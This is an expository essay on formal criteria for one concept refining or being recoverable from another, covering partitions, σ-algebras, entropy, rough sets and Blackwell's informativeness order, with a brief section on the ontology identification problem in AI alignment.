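# When one concept refines another: formal criteria from partitions, coarse-graining and causal abstraction

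## What it means for one concept to refine another

A person's age in years is more detailed than their legal status as a minor or an adult. You can work out someone's legal status from their age, but you can't work out their age from their legal status. Age in years refines legal status, meaning that it distinguishes minors from adults and also distinguishes people of different ages within each group. When one description of a system is more detailed than another, the more detailed one is called the fine-grained model and the other is called the coarse model.

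The sciences repeatedly replace coarse descriptions with finer ones. Some older concepts survive intact as summaries of the new detail, while others turn out to group things differently from the new description. The histories of "jade", "fish" and "temperature" illustrate these outcomes.

### Jade, fish and temperature

Mineralogists found that the stones Europeans called jade are two minerals with different molecular structures, jadeite and nephrite. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim made this a standard example in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992). Every piece of jade is either jadeite or nephrite, so anyone who knows which mineral a stone is also knows whether it is jade.

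The Western word "jade" covers only jadeite and nephrite, but *Broken Bangle* (Liu, Hughes et al., 2025) points out that Chinese has no exact equivalent. The nearest term, *yù*, includes both kinds of jade and also agate, jasper, lapis lazuli, turquoise and other carving stones. Suppose a catalogue sorts stones into "jadeite", "nephrite" and "neither". We can tell from a stone's label whether it is jade, but not always whether it is *yù*, because turquoise, which is *yù*, and coal, which is not, are both labelled "neither". Whether we can still apply a concept therefore depends on which finer model we use.

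The concept "fish" changed in a different way. Pliny the Elder sorted animals by where they lived, and, as Lateral's *When whales were fish* recounts, he grouped whales with the other sea creatures. Later zoologists classed whales as mammals. Neither classification refines the other, because the old one grouped whales with tuna but not rabbits, while the new one groups them with rabbits but not tuna.

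Dupré argues in *Are Whales Fish?* that zoologists did not discover that it was an error to call whales fish. Neither "fish" nor "whale", he argues, matches a group that biologists have a use for. Sharks and salmon are barely more closely related to each other than either is to lampreys. Ordinary speakers don't count dolphins as whales, but dolphins are more closely related to toothed whales than toothed whales are to baleen whales. On his account, whales were fish until speakers stopped counting them as fish. The logical point does not depend on this account of meaning. The old concept of fish cannot be recovered from the division into mammals and non-mammals, but it can be recovered from a longer list that gives every species and its habitat.

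Temperature is the tidiest of the three examples. In a simple gas, it equals a constant times the average kinetic energy (energy of motion) of the molecules. In a toy gas of four molecules, energies of 1, 2, 2 and 3 units average 2, as do energies of 2, 2, 2 and 2, so both arrangements count as equally warm. Real temperature belongs to very large collections of molecules, but the arithmetic is the same. The molecular description fixes the temperature, but many different molecular descriptions give the same temperature. A formula links the two levels and the coarse value is a number, whereas jade needed only a list of two minerals and a yes or no.

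### Concepts as variables

All three cases have the same mathematical form if we treat a concept as a variable. A state is a complete description of a system at the model's level of detail. A function is a rule that gives each input exactly one output. A variable is a function that gives each state a value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) introduces variables in much this way, as functions on "worlds". For example, "jade" gives a stone the value 1 or 0, and "temperature" gives a gas a number. A concept is recoverable from a finer model when its value is a function of that model's variables. Mathematicians make this condition exact by comparing how the two descriptions divide the states into groups.

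This treatment assumes that both concepts describe the same set of states and that each gives every state exactly one value, with no borderline cases. It also assumes that two concepts are the same if they give every state the same value. Philosophers who think of concepts as meanings would object to that last assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) notes that a person can learn something from hearing that George Orwell is Eric Blair, although both names pick out the same man.

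Psychologists also object that a yes-or-no variable loses differences in typicality. People judge apples to be more typical fruit than plums and classify them as fruit more quickly, but the variable gives both a 1. Findings like these led to prototype theory, which holds that a thing falls under a concept when it has enough of the properties associated with that concept. A graded variable, with a high value for apples and a lower one for plums, could capture part of this theory.

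Resemblance does not fully explain how people categorize, though. When asked about a dog that a surgeon has altered to look like a raccoon, most people, including children, still call it a dog. Some psychologists infer that concepts work like the terms of a scientific theory, each getting its content from its relations to the others. If they are right, a change of theory can change the concept itself, and it is no longer obvious what the finer model should recover. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers now largely accept that people categorize using prototypes, remembered examples and theories, and that they use different ones on different occasions. One word may therefore correspond to several variables. For example, a prototype of "cat" leaves out some very odd cats that a theory of cats would include.

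Vagueness is a harder difficulty, and jade is again an example. According to Metapsychology's review of LaPorte's *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, Chinese speakers had a word for nephrite when jadeite reached them, and after a period of debate they extended the word to jadeite. LaPorte thinks they could equally well have refused, and that neither choice would have been a mistake. The review calls either choice a "refinement" of the term, but it uses the word in a different sense, to mean drawing a line where there had been none. If LaPorte is right, then before the debate no function assigned a value to jadeite, and no finer model could have recovered one. The history is contested, and Longy's *Do we need two notions of natural kind* (2018) rejects LaPorte's explanation and argues that scientific kinds and common kinds are two different notions.

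These simplifications make it possible to prove or refute the claim that a concept survives. Strictly, the result applies to a sharpened version of the concept. Sharpening "temperature" loses almost none of its meaning, but sharpening "person" or "harm" may lose a lot of it.

### Causes and interventions

The criteria also use probability distributions and causal models. A probability distribution gives each state a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it is, and these numbers add up to 1. A causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that defines how its value depends on the others or on influences from outside the model.

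This example uses the Stanford Encyclopedia's simplest pair of variables. Let S be 1 if Suzy throws a stone and 0 if she does not, and let W be 1 if the window breaks and 0 if it does not. Suppose Suzy throws on three days out of ten, for reasons outside the model, and the window breaks exactly when she throws. The equation for the window is then W = S.

Someone who comes home to a broken window can be certain that Suzy threw a stone. Someone who breaks the window with a hammer learns nothing about Suzy. An intervention captures the hammer. It replaces the equation of one variable with a fixed value and leaves every other equation alone, and the notation for it is do(W = 1). In symbols:

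- P(S = 1 | W = 1) = 1: given the sight of a broken window, Suzy certainly threw.
- P(S = 1 | do(W = 1)) = 0.3: after the hammer, the chance that she threw is what it always was.

By contrast, intervening on the stone with do(S = 1) makes W equal 1. Probabilities alone could not have shown this asymmetry, because the same figures, three days with a throw and a broken window and seven days with neither, would also fit a model in which broken windows caused Suzy to throw stones. The two models differ in what happens under intervention.

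### Three questions in one word

With these tools it is possible to pull apart three questions that talk of "refinement" tends to run together.

One can compute the old concept's value from the finer model for jade and the two minerals, and for temperature and molecular motion, but not for the old "fish" and the division into mammals and non-mammals.

A concept can be computable from a finer one and still be a poor guide to its own future. If "hot" applies to any cup of coffee above 60 degrees, a thermometer reading settles whether a cup is hot. But a cup at 61 degrees and a cup at 90 are both hot, and after five minutes in an ordinary room only one of them still will be. Someone who knew only that both were hot could not have said which. By contrast, for similar cups in a room that stays at 20 degrees, the current temperature is nearly all one needs to forecast the next reading.

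A finer description can show that acting on a concept has no definite effect. Suppose Suzy's stones turn out to be of two sorts, pebbles that bounce off the window and rocks that break it. Whether she throws is still easy to compute from the finer description, and if she has only ever thrown rocks, the equation W = S (the window breaks exactly when Suzy throws) fits every observation so far. But the intervention "make Suzy throw a stone" is ambiguous, because the window breaks if she throws a rock and not if she throws a pebble. No number of those past observations would have revealed the ambiguity.

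Kim's jade example shows what the last two questions have in common. He supposes that people have seen millions of pieces of green jade and taken them as strong evidence that all jade is green. They then check the records and find that every piece was jadeite. The evidence now bears only on jadeite, and the colour of nephrite is an open question, although "jade" is as easy to define as before. Kim also considers the objection that one could split emeralds into African and non-African ones, and nobody thinks this weakens the evidence that emeralds are green. He replies that we believe the two groups of emeralds are alike in the way that matters, whereas jadeite and nephrite may not be.

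A split is harmless when the things on either side of it behave alike. In the coffee case, this means they change in the same way over time, and in Suzy's case, that they respond in the same way to interference, though computability requires neither.

### Human concepts in an AI's model

In AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what people intend, the question appears as the ontology identification problem, which is how to locate a human concept in a system whose model of the world is built from other terms. The tutorial *Ontology identification* describes an AI whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible, where the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Programmers who knew atomic physics but not nuclear physics could write that goal for a model in which atoms are the basic objects. But once the AI learns about nuclei,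 atoms are no longer basic objects in its model. The common-sense solution is to redefine carbon as any atom whose nucleus has six protons, but the tutorial gives no general formula for that step. The old definition also leaves some cases unsettled. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and whether it should count as carbon depends partly on what one values. Forbidding the AI to think in terms of anything except atoms makes the problem worse. Its simplest explanation of the evidence becomes a gigantic computer made of classical atoms that simulates quantum physics, and it then tries to make diamonds in the imagined universe that contains the computer. According to the tutorial, trouble is likely to start long before the AI discovers new physics, since it need only find a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

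Opinions differ on how often human concepts will get lost like this. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth sets out the hope that most of them can be translated faithfully into the terms of a powerful AI, and that the translations are not very long. He and others have since tried to make the idea precise with "natural latents", hidden variables that differently built models should have in common. Wentworth says that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent voice on the dangers of advanced AI, fears that a powerful AI will think in categories so alien that human ones have no faithful counterpart. Wentworth put the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this at 10 to 20 per cent.

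In a reply under the post, a commenter who is apparently Yudkowsky says he would not be surprised to find something like "electron" in an AI's model. He expects much larger differences in concepts whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them, such as "easy to understand", and he includes human values in that group. Another commenter answers that an AI which predicts people well will probably need variables for what people value, because those values drive what people do. Nobody in the exchange offers measurements to support these expectations. Wentworth does not expect the fear to come true, but he adds that describing it as concepts with no translation at all oversimplifies it. If Yudkowsky is right, Wentworth would expect faithful translations to exist but to be very long. A human concept could be a function of the AI's variables and still be so intricate that people would need extreme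 precision to build it into the system's goals.

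## The basic test: is the concept a function of the finer model?

The basic test is whether the concept can be recovered from the finer model by some function. We can tell whether such a function exists without finding it, because it exists exactly when any two states that the finer model groups together are also grouped together by the concept. A single throw of a die illustrates this.

### Variables and their partitions

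The states are the six faces of the die. A partition divides the states into non-empty groups, called cells, so that each state is in exactly one cell. Every variable induces a partition in which two states share a cell exactly when the variable has the same value for both.

Let h be a variable with the value "low" for faces 1 and 2, "middle" for 3 and 4, and "high" for 5 and 6. Its cells are {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6}. Here h is the finer model, and the other columns of the table are concepts we might try to recover from it.

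| Face | h | At most 2? | Even? | Prime? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | yes | no | no |
| 2 | low | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | middle | no | no | yes |
| 4 | middle | no | yes | no |
| 5 | high | no | no | yes |
| 6 | high | no | yes | no |

A partition leaves out the names of the values. "At most 2" and "at least 3" have the same partition, though their yes and no answers are swapped, and h would keep its partition if its values were renamed red, green and blue. Nothing is lost, because anyone who knows a value under one set of names can translate it into the other. Delsol, Rioul and colleagues (2023), in *An information theoretic condition for perfect reconstruction*, trace this view to a little-known 1953 article by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon proposed that the information in a variable is the variable itself, up to reversible re-encoding. He distinguished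 this from the amount of information, which is measured in bits.

Partition P refines partition Q when every cell of P lies inside one cell of Q. The partition of h refines the partition of "at most 2", because {1,2} is a cell of both and the other two cells of h's partition lie inside {3,4,5,6}. The partition of h does not refine the partition of "even", because {1,2} has one face in {1,3,5} and one in {2,4,6}. One variable refines another when its partition refines the other's partition.

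### Why refinement and recoverability coincide

Write g∘h for "apply h, then apply g to the result". Let f and h be variables on the same states. Then there is a function g with f = g∘h exactly when the partition of h refines the partition of f. The proof has two halves:

- Suppose f = g∘h. If two states have the same value of h, then g gives the same output for both, so they have the same value of f. Every cell of h therefore lies inside one cell of f.
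- Suppose every cell of h lies inside one cell of f. Then f has a single value on each cell of h. Let g send each value of h to the value that f has on that cell. Then g(h(s)) = f(s) for every state s.

*The Logic of Partitions* (Ellerman, 2009) describes the g in the second half as the unique map that takes each cell of the finer partition to the coarser cell containing it. For "at most 2", g sends low to "yes", and middle and high to "no". For "even" there is no such g, since g(low) would have to be "no" for face 1 and "yes" for face 2.

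A claim of recoverability is therefore false if the concept separates even one pair of states that the finer variable merges. Ellerman calls a pair of states in different cells a distinction, and he restates refinement as the condition that every distinction of Q is also a distinction of P, where P is the finer partition. The six faces form 15 pairs, and h separates 12 of them. "At most 2" separates eight pairs, all among those 12. "Even" separates nine, including the three that h merges: {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6}.

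A yes-or-no concept is recoverable from h when the states where the answer is yes form a union of cells of h. Svozil (2026), in *The Logic of Partitions and Partition Logics*, calls these unions the decidable events of the partition. Three cells have 2³ = 8 unions, including the empty set (a concept that is never true) and the whole set (one that is always true). The six faces have 2⁶ = 64 subsets, so someone who knows only h can decide 8 of the 64 yes-or-no concepts. "Even" and "prime" are not among the eight, and neither is "at least 4", although it splits only one of the three cells.

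The test puts no limit on how complicated g can be. Even a look-up table with a billion unrelated entries would satisfy it, which is one reason passing the test proves little by itself.

### The lattice of partitions

Refinement is a partial order, so there are pairs of partitions in which neither refines the other. For example, h has three values and "even" has two, but neither refines the other. The finest partition gives every state its own cell, so every concept is recoverable from it. The coarsest partition has one cell, so only constant concepts are recoverable from it.

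Any two partitions have a common refinement, which is the coarsest partition that refines both. Its cells are the non-empty overlaps between a cell of one and a cell of the other. For h and "even", these cells are the six single faces, so someone who knows the values of both variables knows the exact throw.

Two partitions also have a common coarsening, which is the finest partition that both of them refine. Two states are in the same cell of the common coarsening if a chain of links connects them, where each link joins two states that share a cell in either partition. Face 1 links to 2 through h, 2 links to 4 and 6 through "even", and then 4 links to 3 and 6 links to 5 through h. This connects all six faces, so the common coarsening of h and "even" has one cell. Only a concept that is constant across all six faces can be recovered from h alone and also from "even" alone.

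Two partitions can share a concept even when they share no cell. In Svozil's example with eight states, one partition is {1,2}, {3,4}, {5,6}, {7,8} and the other is {1,3}, {2,4}, {5,7}, {6,8}. Their common coarsening has the cells {1,2,3,4} and {5,6,7,8}, so you can recover whether the state is at most 4 from either partition. Such shared concepts are not hard to find in practice. Delsol and colleagues give an algorithm that follows the links, and its running time grows with the square of the total number of values of the two variables.

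In economics, *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) uses the common coarsening to define common knowledge, meaning what two people both know, both know that the other knows, and so on without end. If one person sees only h and another sees only whether the throw is even, their common knowledge is only that the die shows one of its six faces.

Mathematicians call this structure the partition lattice. A lattice is an ordered collection in which any two members have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. The number of partitions of a set, called its Bell number, grows very fast with the size of the set, from 15 for four states to 203 for six and 115,975 for ten. Any partition that h refines must be made by merging whole cells of h. Since h has three cells, there are only five such partitions, including h itself. Although h merges each face with just one other, only 5 of the 203 ways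 of classifying the faces are recoverable from it.

Texts disagree about whether the finest partition goes at the top or the bottom of the lattice. Ellerman and Svozil put it at the top, so "join" means common refinement and "meet" means common coarsening. *Negation and Implication in Partition Logic* (2020) warns that many textbooks, including Birkhoff's and Grätzer's, use the opposite lattice and interchange the two words. Aumann defined both words in footnotes. "Common refinement" and "common coarsening" mean the same thing under either convention.

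### Recovering a concept from several variables

Most models have many variables, and a concept may be recoverable from several of them together but not from any one alone. On the die, "prime" can't be recovered from h, which merges 1 with 2, or from "even", which merges 2 with 4. Someone who knows both can work it out, because an even face is prime when it is low and an odd face is prime when it is not low. The partition of a pair of variables is their common refinement, so to test a whole model we check whether the common refinement of all its variables refines the concept.

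Gottwald and Braun (2024) discuss a starker case in *On the Structure of Information*. Two people toss fair coins independently, and the concept is whether the coins show different faces. If you see only one coin, the chance that they differ is still one half, but if you see both, you know the answer.

So we can't test a model by checking its variables one at a time and adding up what each contributes. Each coin's common coarsening with the concept is a single cell, and combining two single-cell partitions gives a single cell. Yet the common coarsening of the concept with the pair of coins is the concept itself. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) uses this example to show that the lattice of partitions is not distributive, so it has no counterpart to the arithmetic rule a(b + c) = ab + ac. *A Group Theoretic Model for Information* (2007) explains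 that we should not expect such rules to hold in general, because any finite lattice, however irregular, fits inside the lattice of partitions of some finite set.

Different variables can supply what a coarse variable leaves out. For example, adding either "is it even?" or "is it 1, 4 or 5?" to h gives the exact face. Delsol and colleagues prove that whenever X is a function of Y, some further variable supplies exactly what X lacks and has nothing in common with X, and they point out that this variable is not unique.

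### Infinitely many states

The proof above doesn't depend on the number of states, so it also holds for infinite sets. But an exact value of a continuous quantity, such as position or temperature, usually has probability zero, so the probabilities of single cells are no longer informative. We also want to be able to calculate probabilities for the output of g, which an arbitrary function may not allow.

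Mathematicians handle this by working with yes-or-no questions instead of cells. A σ-algebra is a collection of sets of states. It contains the set of all states, the complement of each of its members, and the union of any countable list of its members (one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on). The σ-algebra of a variable h, written σ(h), contains the questions about the state that you can answer from the value of h. For the die, these are the eight unions of cells. For a thermometer reading, they include "is it above 60 degrees?" and "is it between 20 and 25?".

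Formally, each member of σ(h) is the set of states at which h has a value in some measurable set B. For a real-valued variable, the measurable sets are the Borel sets, which are the members of the smallest σ-algebra that contains all the intervals. A variable f is measurable with respect to σ(h) when every member of σ(f) is also a member of σ(h), written σ(f) ⊆ σ(h).

The Doob–Dynkin lemma is the counterpart of the factorisation result. In the version given in *On Skorohod spaces as universal sample path spaces*, if f and h are measurable variables and f takes values in a standard Borel space, then a measurable g with f = g∘h exists exactly when σ(f) ⊆ σ(h). The real line and the spaces of finite lists and infinite sequences of real numbers are all standard Borel, so ordinary physical quantities easily meet the requirement on f. *Latent Process Generator Matching* (2026) states a version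 for a countable family of variables taken jointly, which is needed for a model with many variables.

Taraldsen (2018), in *Optimal Learning from the Doob-Dynkin lemma*, shows why some condition on the values of f is necessary. Suppose the only measurable sets of values for f are the empty set and the set of all values. Then f is measurable with respect to any h, even a constant one. But if f takes two values and h takes only one, f is not a function of h. The measurable sets must therefore distinguish the values of f. Taraldsen proves that this is enough for a measurable g on the values that h actually takes. The stronger standard Borel condition lets us extend g to the whole space in which h takes values.

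When a variable has countably many values, its partition and its σ-algebra contain the same information. With uncountably many states, the information can differ, depending on how we construct one from the other. Gottwald and Braun repeat a standard example about the numbers from 0 to 1. Let P be the partition into single points, and let Q have two cells, the numbers below one half and the rest. P refines Q, since anyone who knows the exact number knows which half it is in. But the smallest σ-algebra that contains every cell of P doesn't contain the lower half. Because a σ-algebra only has to be closed under countable unions, this one consists of the countable sets and their complements, and the lower half is neither. If we used this σ-algebra to represent what an observer of P knows, it would imply that someone who knows the exact number can't tell whether it is below one half.

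Economists have drawn different lessons from such cases. Dubra and Echenique (2001), in *Measurability Is Not About Information*, show that a more informative signal need not generate a finer σ-algebra. In the published version, *Information is not about measurability* (2004), they construct a decision-maker who prefers less information to more and conclude that σ-algebras do not adequately model what a signal conveys. Hervés-Beloso and Monteiro (2013), in *Information and σ-algebras*, show, however, that a larger σ-algebra does mean more information if a countable list of sets generates it. No such list generates the σ-algebra of countable sets and their complements. *Formalization of Information* replies that Hervés-Beloso and Monteiro's two methods, one for turning partitions into σ-algebras and one for the reverse, rest on two different notions of information, belief and knowledge.

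The recoverability test can avoid most of this dispute. Gottwald and Braun take all measurable unions of cells, including uncountable ones, which gives the σ-algebra generated by the variable itself. In the example, the σ-algebra for the exact number then contains every Borel set, including the lower half. With this choice, the two orderings agree again for partitions that come from random variables, except on sets of probability zero.

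### Zero conditional entropy

If the states have probabilities, there is also a numerical version of the test. The entropy of a variable, H(f), measures in bits how uncertain its value is:

H(f) = −Σ P(f = y) log₂ P(f = y), summing over the values y of f.

The conditional entropy H(f | h) is the uncertainty about f that remains, on average, for someone who knows h. To calculate it, find the entropy of f within each cell of h and average the results, weighting each cell by its probability:

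H(f | h) = Σ P(h = x) H(f | h = x), summing over the values x of h.

On a fair die, "at most 2" has an entropy of about 0.92 bits. Given h, its entropy is 0, because its value is constant within each cell. "Even" has an entropy of 1 bit, and given h it still has 1 bit, because each cell contains one odd and one even face. When f has finitely many values, H(f | h) = 0 exactly when there is a function g such that f = g∘h with probability 1. According to *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems*, Shannon defined his ordering of variables by the equation H(f | h) = 0.

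A model can have higher entropy than a concept without determining that concept, so comparing entropies cannot replace the test. On the fair die, h has an entropy of about 1.58 bits and "even" has 1 bit, but knowing h gives no information about whether the throw is even.

The words "with probability 1" matter too. Suppose the die is loaded so that it never shows 1, 4 or 5. The remaining faces are 2, 3 and 6, so a low throw is always even, a middle throw is always odd and a high throw is always even. H(even | h) is now zero, although h does not refine "even". This rule would fit a million throws of the loaded die perfectly, but it would fail the first time an ordinary die showed a 1. Refinement must hold for every state, whereas zero conditional entropy ignores states with zero probability. For a finite set of states, the two conditions agree if every state has a nonzero probability.

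With continuous variables, the proviso is hard to avoid. *Sheaf Semantics of Probabilistic Programs* (2026) notes that two functions that both recover a variable must agree "almost everywhere", meaning they can differ only on a set of probability zero. The entropy formula is also less useful here because, as Gottwald and Braun observe, the entropy of a continuous variable can be infinite. In that case, we check directly whether f = g∘h with probability 1.

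### One shared set of states

Every version of the test relies on the earlier assumption that both descriptions share one set of states. Gottwald and Braun add that this set must be rich enough to model all the measurements of interest together. In the die example, the set is given. If the concept and the finer model come from different theories, someone has to construct the set by deciding which values of the concept can occur with which values of the finer model.

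That decision can change the result. Svozil compares two sets of three-digit binary strings. One contains all eight strings, and the other contains only the four with an even number of 1s (000, 011, 101 and 110). In both sets, each digit is 0 in half the strings and 1 in the other half. But the first two digits determine the third only in the set of four.

Temperature works the same way. Suppose each state pairs the energies of a gas's molecules with a temperature. The temperature is recoverable from the energies if we admit only the pairs that physics allows, but not if we admit every pair we can write down. So a claim that a concept is recoverable from a finer model is also a claim about how the two are connected in the world, and it needs evidence from outside the mathematics of partitions.

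## Partial overlap, noise and undefined cases

The concept "at least 4" fails the basic test against h, the variable that sorts the faces of a die into low {1,2}, middle {3,4} and high {5,6}, but it fails only in the middle cell. Someone who knows h can tell whether a low or high throw is at least 4, and has to guess only after a middle one. "Even" fails in all three cells. The basic test rejects both concepts without showing this difference, so we need a way to describe how far a concept is from being recoverable.

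### Rough sets

In the early 1980s the computer scientist Zdzisław Pawlak proposed enclosing a concept between two others whose membership can be determined from the finer model. Let X be the set of states that fall under the concept. The lower approximation of X is the union of the cells that lie inside X, and the upper approximation is the union of the cells that overlap X (Yao, Wong and Lin, 1997, *A Review of Rough Set Models*).

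For "at least 4", X is {4,5,6}. The only cell inside X is {5,6}, so that is the lower approximation. The cells {3,4} and {5,6} overlap X, so the upper approximation is {3,4,5,6}. A throw in the lower approximation is certainly at least 4, and a throw outside the upper approximation certainly isn't. The faces in between, {3,4}, form the boundary. Pawlak called a concept rough if it has a boundary and crisp if it has none, so the crisp concepts are exactly the recoverable ones.

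You can't always compute the approximations of a compound concept from those of its parts. The lower approximation of "is it a 3?" is empty, and that of "at least 4" is {5,6}. Joining the two concepts with "or" gives "at least 3", which is crisp under h even though neither part is, so its lower approximation is {3,4,5,6}.

Pawlak's dependency degree is the share of states for which the model determines the answer, whether yes or no. Here h determines it for 1, 2, 5 and 6, so the degree is 4/6. It is 1 for "at most 2" and 0 for "even". The degree counts states without weighting them by probability. If a loaded die showed a 3 or a 4 only once in a hundred throws, someone who knew h would hardly ever have to guess, but the degree would still be 4/6.

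### Measures that use probabilities

If the faces are equally likely, we can also measure the failure of "at least 4" in three other ways.

- **Error of the best guess.** A middle throw comes up a third of the time, and any guess about it is wrong half the time. The best possible guesser errs once in six throws.
- **Conditional entropy.** A middle throw leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the concept and the other throws leave none, so the average is 1/3 of a bit.
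- **Variation of information.** This is the conditional entropy in both directions added together, H(f | h) + H(h | f). Someone who knows only whether the throw is at least 4 is still uncertain about h by about 0.92 bits, so the total is about 1.25 bits.

Variation of information is a distance between partitions that is zero only when the two are the same, apart from states of probability zero. It is useful for checking whether two people classify things in nearly the same way, but it is a poor guide to recoverability because it also counts the detail that the concept leaves out. For example, a constant concept is trivially recoverable from h, yet its distance from h is about 1.58 bits, which is greater than the distance between "at least 4" and h.

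The other measures can also conflict. One example uses a fair twenty-sided die and the concept "more than 10". Model A has three cells: 1 to 7, 8 to 13, and 14 to 20. Model B has two cells, each with one exception: 1 to 9 together with 20, and 10 to 19.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency degree | 0.70 | 0 |
| Error of the best guess | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Conditional entropy (bits) | 0.30 | 0.47 |
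| Variation of information (bits) | 1.18 | 0.94 |

Model A is better by dependency degree and conditional entropy, and Model B is better by the other two measures. B is the better choice when an answer is required after every throw, because it leads to fewer mistakes. If declining to answer is allowed, A is better because it gives certainty on 14 of the 20 faces, while B never does.

Conditional entropy ranks A above B because even a few exceptions in a cell add a lot of uncertainty. A cell split evenly between yes and no leaves 1 bit of uncertainty and a 50 per cent chance of error. A cell split nine to one has a fifth of that chance of error but almost half the uncertainty. Variation of information ranks B above A because A has a third cell that matches nothing in the concept. All four measures concern classification, and none measures errors in the predicted effects of an intervention.

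### Noisy information

So far the state has completely fixed what the observer sees. Real instruments make errors, so the same temperature can produce different readings. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell found a way to compare such sources. One source is at least as informative as another if you can simulate the other by adding noise to its readings. In symbols, if a is a reading of the better source, b a reading of the worse one and s the state, there must be probabilities β(b | a) such that

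P(b | s) = Σ P(a | s) β(b | a), summing over the readings a.

Here β(b | a) is the probability of recording b after seeing a. It must not depend on s, because whoever adds the noise doesn't know the state. Blackwell proved that this condition holds exactly when every decision-maker would do at least as well with the better source, whatever their payoffs and prior probabilities.

The order leaves some sources unranked. For example, neither model of the twenty-sided die is at least as informative as the other about "more than 10". You can't simulate B from A, because any guess based on A is wrong at least 15 per cent of the time, while a guess based on B can be wrong only 10 per cent of the time. You can't simulate A from B either, because A sometimes gives a certain answer, and adding noise to B's uncertain readings never produces one. So no single number could have settled which model was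 better.

Blackwell's order is also less regular than the lattice of partitions. Bertschinger and Rauh (2014) prove in *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* that two sources need not have a least upper bound or a greatest lower bound, so there is not always a counterpart to the common refinement or common coarsening of two partitions. Counting bits is not a reliable substitute for the order. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017) show in *Coarse-Graining and the Blackwell Order* that coarse-graining the input to a noisy channel never increases the number of bits it carries about the state, but can make it more useful for a particular decision.

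### Two thermometers

Suppose a room is either warm or cold. One thermometer is right 3/4 of the time and another 2/3 of the time, whether the room is warm or cold, and their errors are independent. *Strong Dominance for Dynamic Signals* (Whitmeyer and Williams, 2024) uses a pair of sources with these accuracies.

You can simulate the worse thermometer by reading the better one and rolling a fair die. If the die shows 1, you write down the opposite of the reading, and otherwise you copy it. The result is correct with probability 3/4 × 5/6 + 1/4 × 1/6 = 2/3, the same as for the worse thermometer. So the better thermometer is at least as informative in Blackwell's sense.

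Yet the worse thermometer's actual reading is not a function of the better one's, and the two agree only 7 times in 12. If warm and cold are equally likely, reading the better thermometer still leaves about 0.98 bits of uncertainty about the other's reading, out of a maximum of 1. "More informative" is therefore a weaker relation than "refines".

The worse thermometer can also still be useful alongside the better one. In Whitmeyer and Williams's example, adapted to the room, the initial chance that the room is warm is 4/5, and the decision-maker will act as if it is warm only when that chance is at least 10/11. A warm reading on the better thermometer raises the chance to 12/13, so the decision-maker would act as if the room is warm. If the worse thermometer then reads cold, the chance falls to 6/7, which is below the threshold and changes the decision.

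Surprisingly, the decision-maker in this example should also read the worse thermometer first if she can act after one reading or pay a small cost to wait for the other. A cold reading on either thermometer rules out acting as if the room is warm, so she waits only if the first reading is warm. Her final choice is the same in either order, but she pays to wait with probability 13/20 if she starts with the better thermometer and 3/5 if she starts with the worse one. Whitmeyer and Williams adapted this from 1996 work by Eitan Greenshtein.

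### Between "more informative" and "refines"

Economists can compare noisy sources by refinement if they enlarge the set of states. In *Information Hierarchies*, Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2021) pair each state of the world with a random number and let the pair determine every source's reading. Each source then partitions the set of pairs, and they call this partition a signal. If one signal refines another, anyone who sees the finer one's reading also knows the coarser one's.

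They place a further relation between refinement and Blackwell's order. Suppose Ann sees one signal and Ben sees another. The relation holds if, for every probability Ben might give to a warm room, Ann's probabilities average to that number across the cases where he gives it. Refinement implies this relation, because extra evidence can't change a belief on average, and the relation implies Blackwell's order. The thermometers don't satisfy it. If warm and cold are equally likely at the start and Ben's worse thermometer reads warm, he puts the chance of warmth at 2/3. Ann has only the better thermometer, and her average in those cases is 13/24, or about 0.54.

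Refinement can be partly recovered from Blackwell's order. Jerry Green and Nancy Stokey proved in 1978 that whenever one source is at least as informative as another, we can construct two signals with the same accuracies as the originals in which the better one refines the worse one. In the simulation above, for example, someone who sees the better thermometer and the die knows exactly what the simulated thermometer reads, and the die adds nothing to what she knows about the room.

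Brooks and colleagues show that this need not work for more than two sources. In their counterexample, Ann's source is more informative than Ben's and Cat's, and both of those are more informative than Dan's. Suppose each better signal refined each worse one. Then whenever Dan puts the chance of warmth at 1/6, Ben must too. Ann is certain of warmth only when Ben is, so she can't be certain in these cases. But in some of them Cat must put the chance at 2/3, and in some of those Ann must be certain, which is a contradiction. They prove that a ranking avoids such failures, whatever the sources, exactly when a diagram of it contains no loops. The ranking here has a loop because two paths lead from Ann down to Dan, one through Ben and one through Cat.

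*Comparisons of Signals* (2024), by the same three economists, gives a condition for one signal to be more valuable than another whatever the decision and whatever else the observer can see. Under this condition, called reveal-or-refine, each reading of the more valuable signal must either reveal the state of the world or determine the reading of the other signal. This is slightly weaker than refinement. A perfect thermometer satisfies it against any other thermometer, even one whose readings it cannot predict, because someone who already knows the temperature doesn't need a second reading.

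The thermometer that is right 3/4 of the time does not satisfy this condition. Suppose a technician leaves a note recording whether the worse thermometer is correct today. If you have the worse thermometer, the note lets you work out the temperature for certain, since you can reverse a wrong reading, but it does not help if you have the better one. Whitmeyer and Williams extend the result to information that arrives over time, where the condition must hold in every period.

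We can thus use Blackwell's order to choose a source when we can have only one, but not to decide whether a concept in one model is recoverable from another. A more capable model could predict the world better than ours in every respect without its output determining our model's output.

### Concepts with no verdict

On a middle throw of the die, the question "is it at least 4?" has an answer, but someone who knows only h can't find it. Other concepts are undefined for some states, so even someone who knows the exact state can't say whether they apply.

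Suppose a player wins a game on a 5 or 6 and loses on a 1 or 2, but the rules don't cover 3 or 4. We can adapt the basic test by applying it only to the states with a verdict. The concept is recoverable wherever it applies if any two such states in the same cell have the same verdict, as they do in this game.

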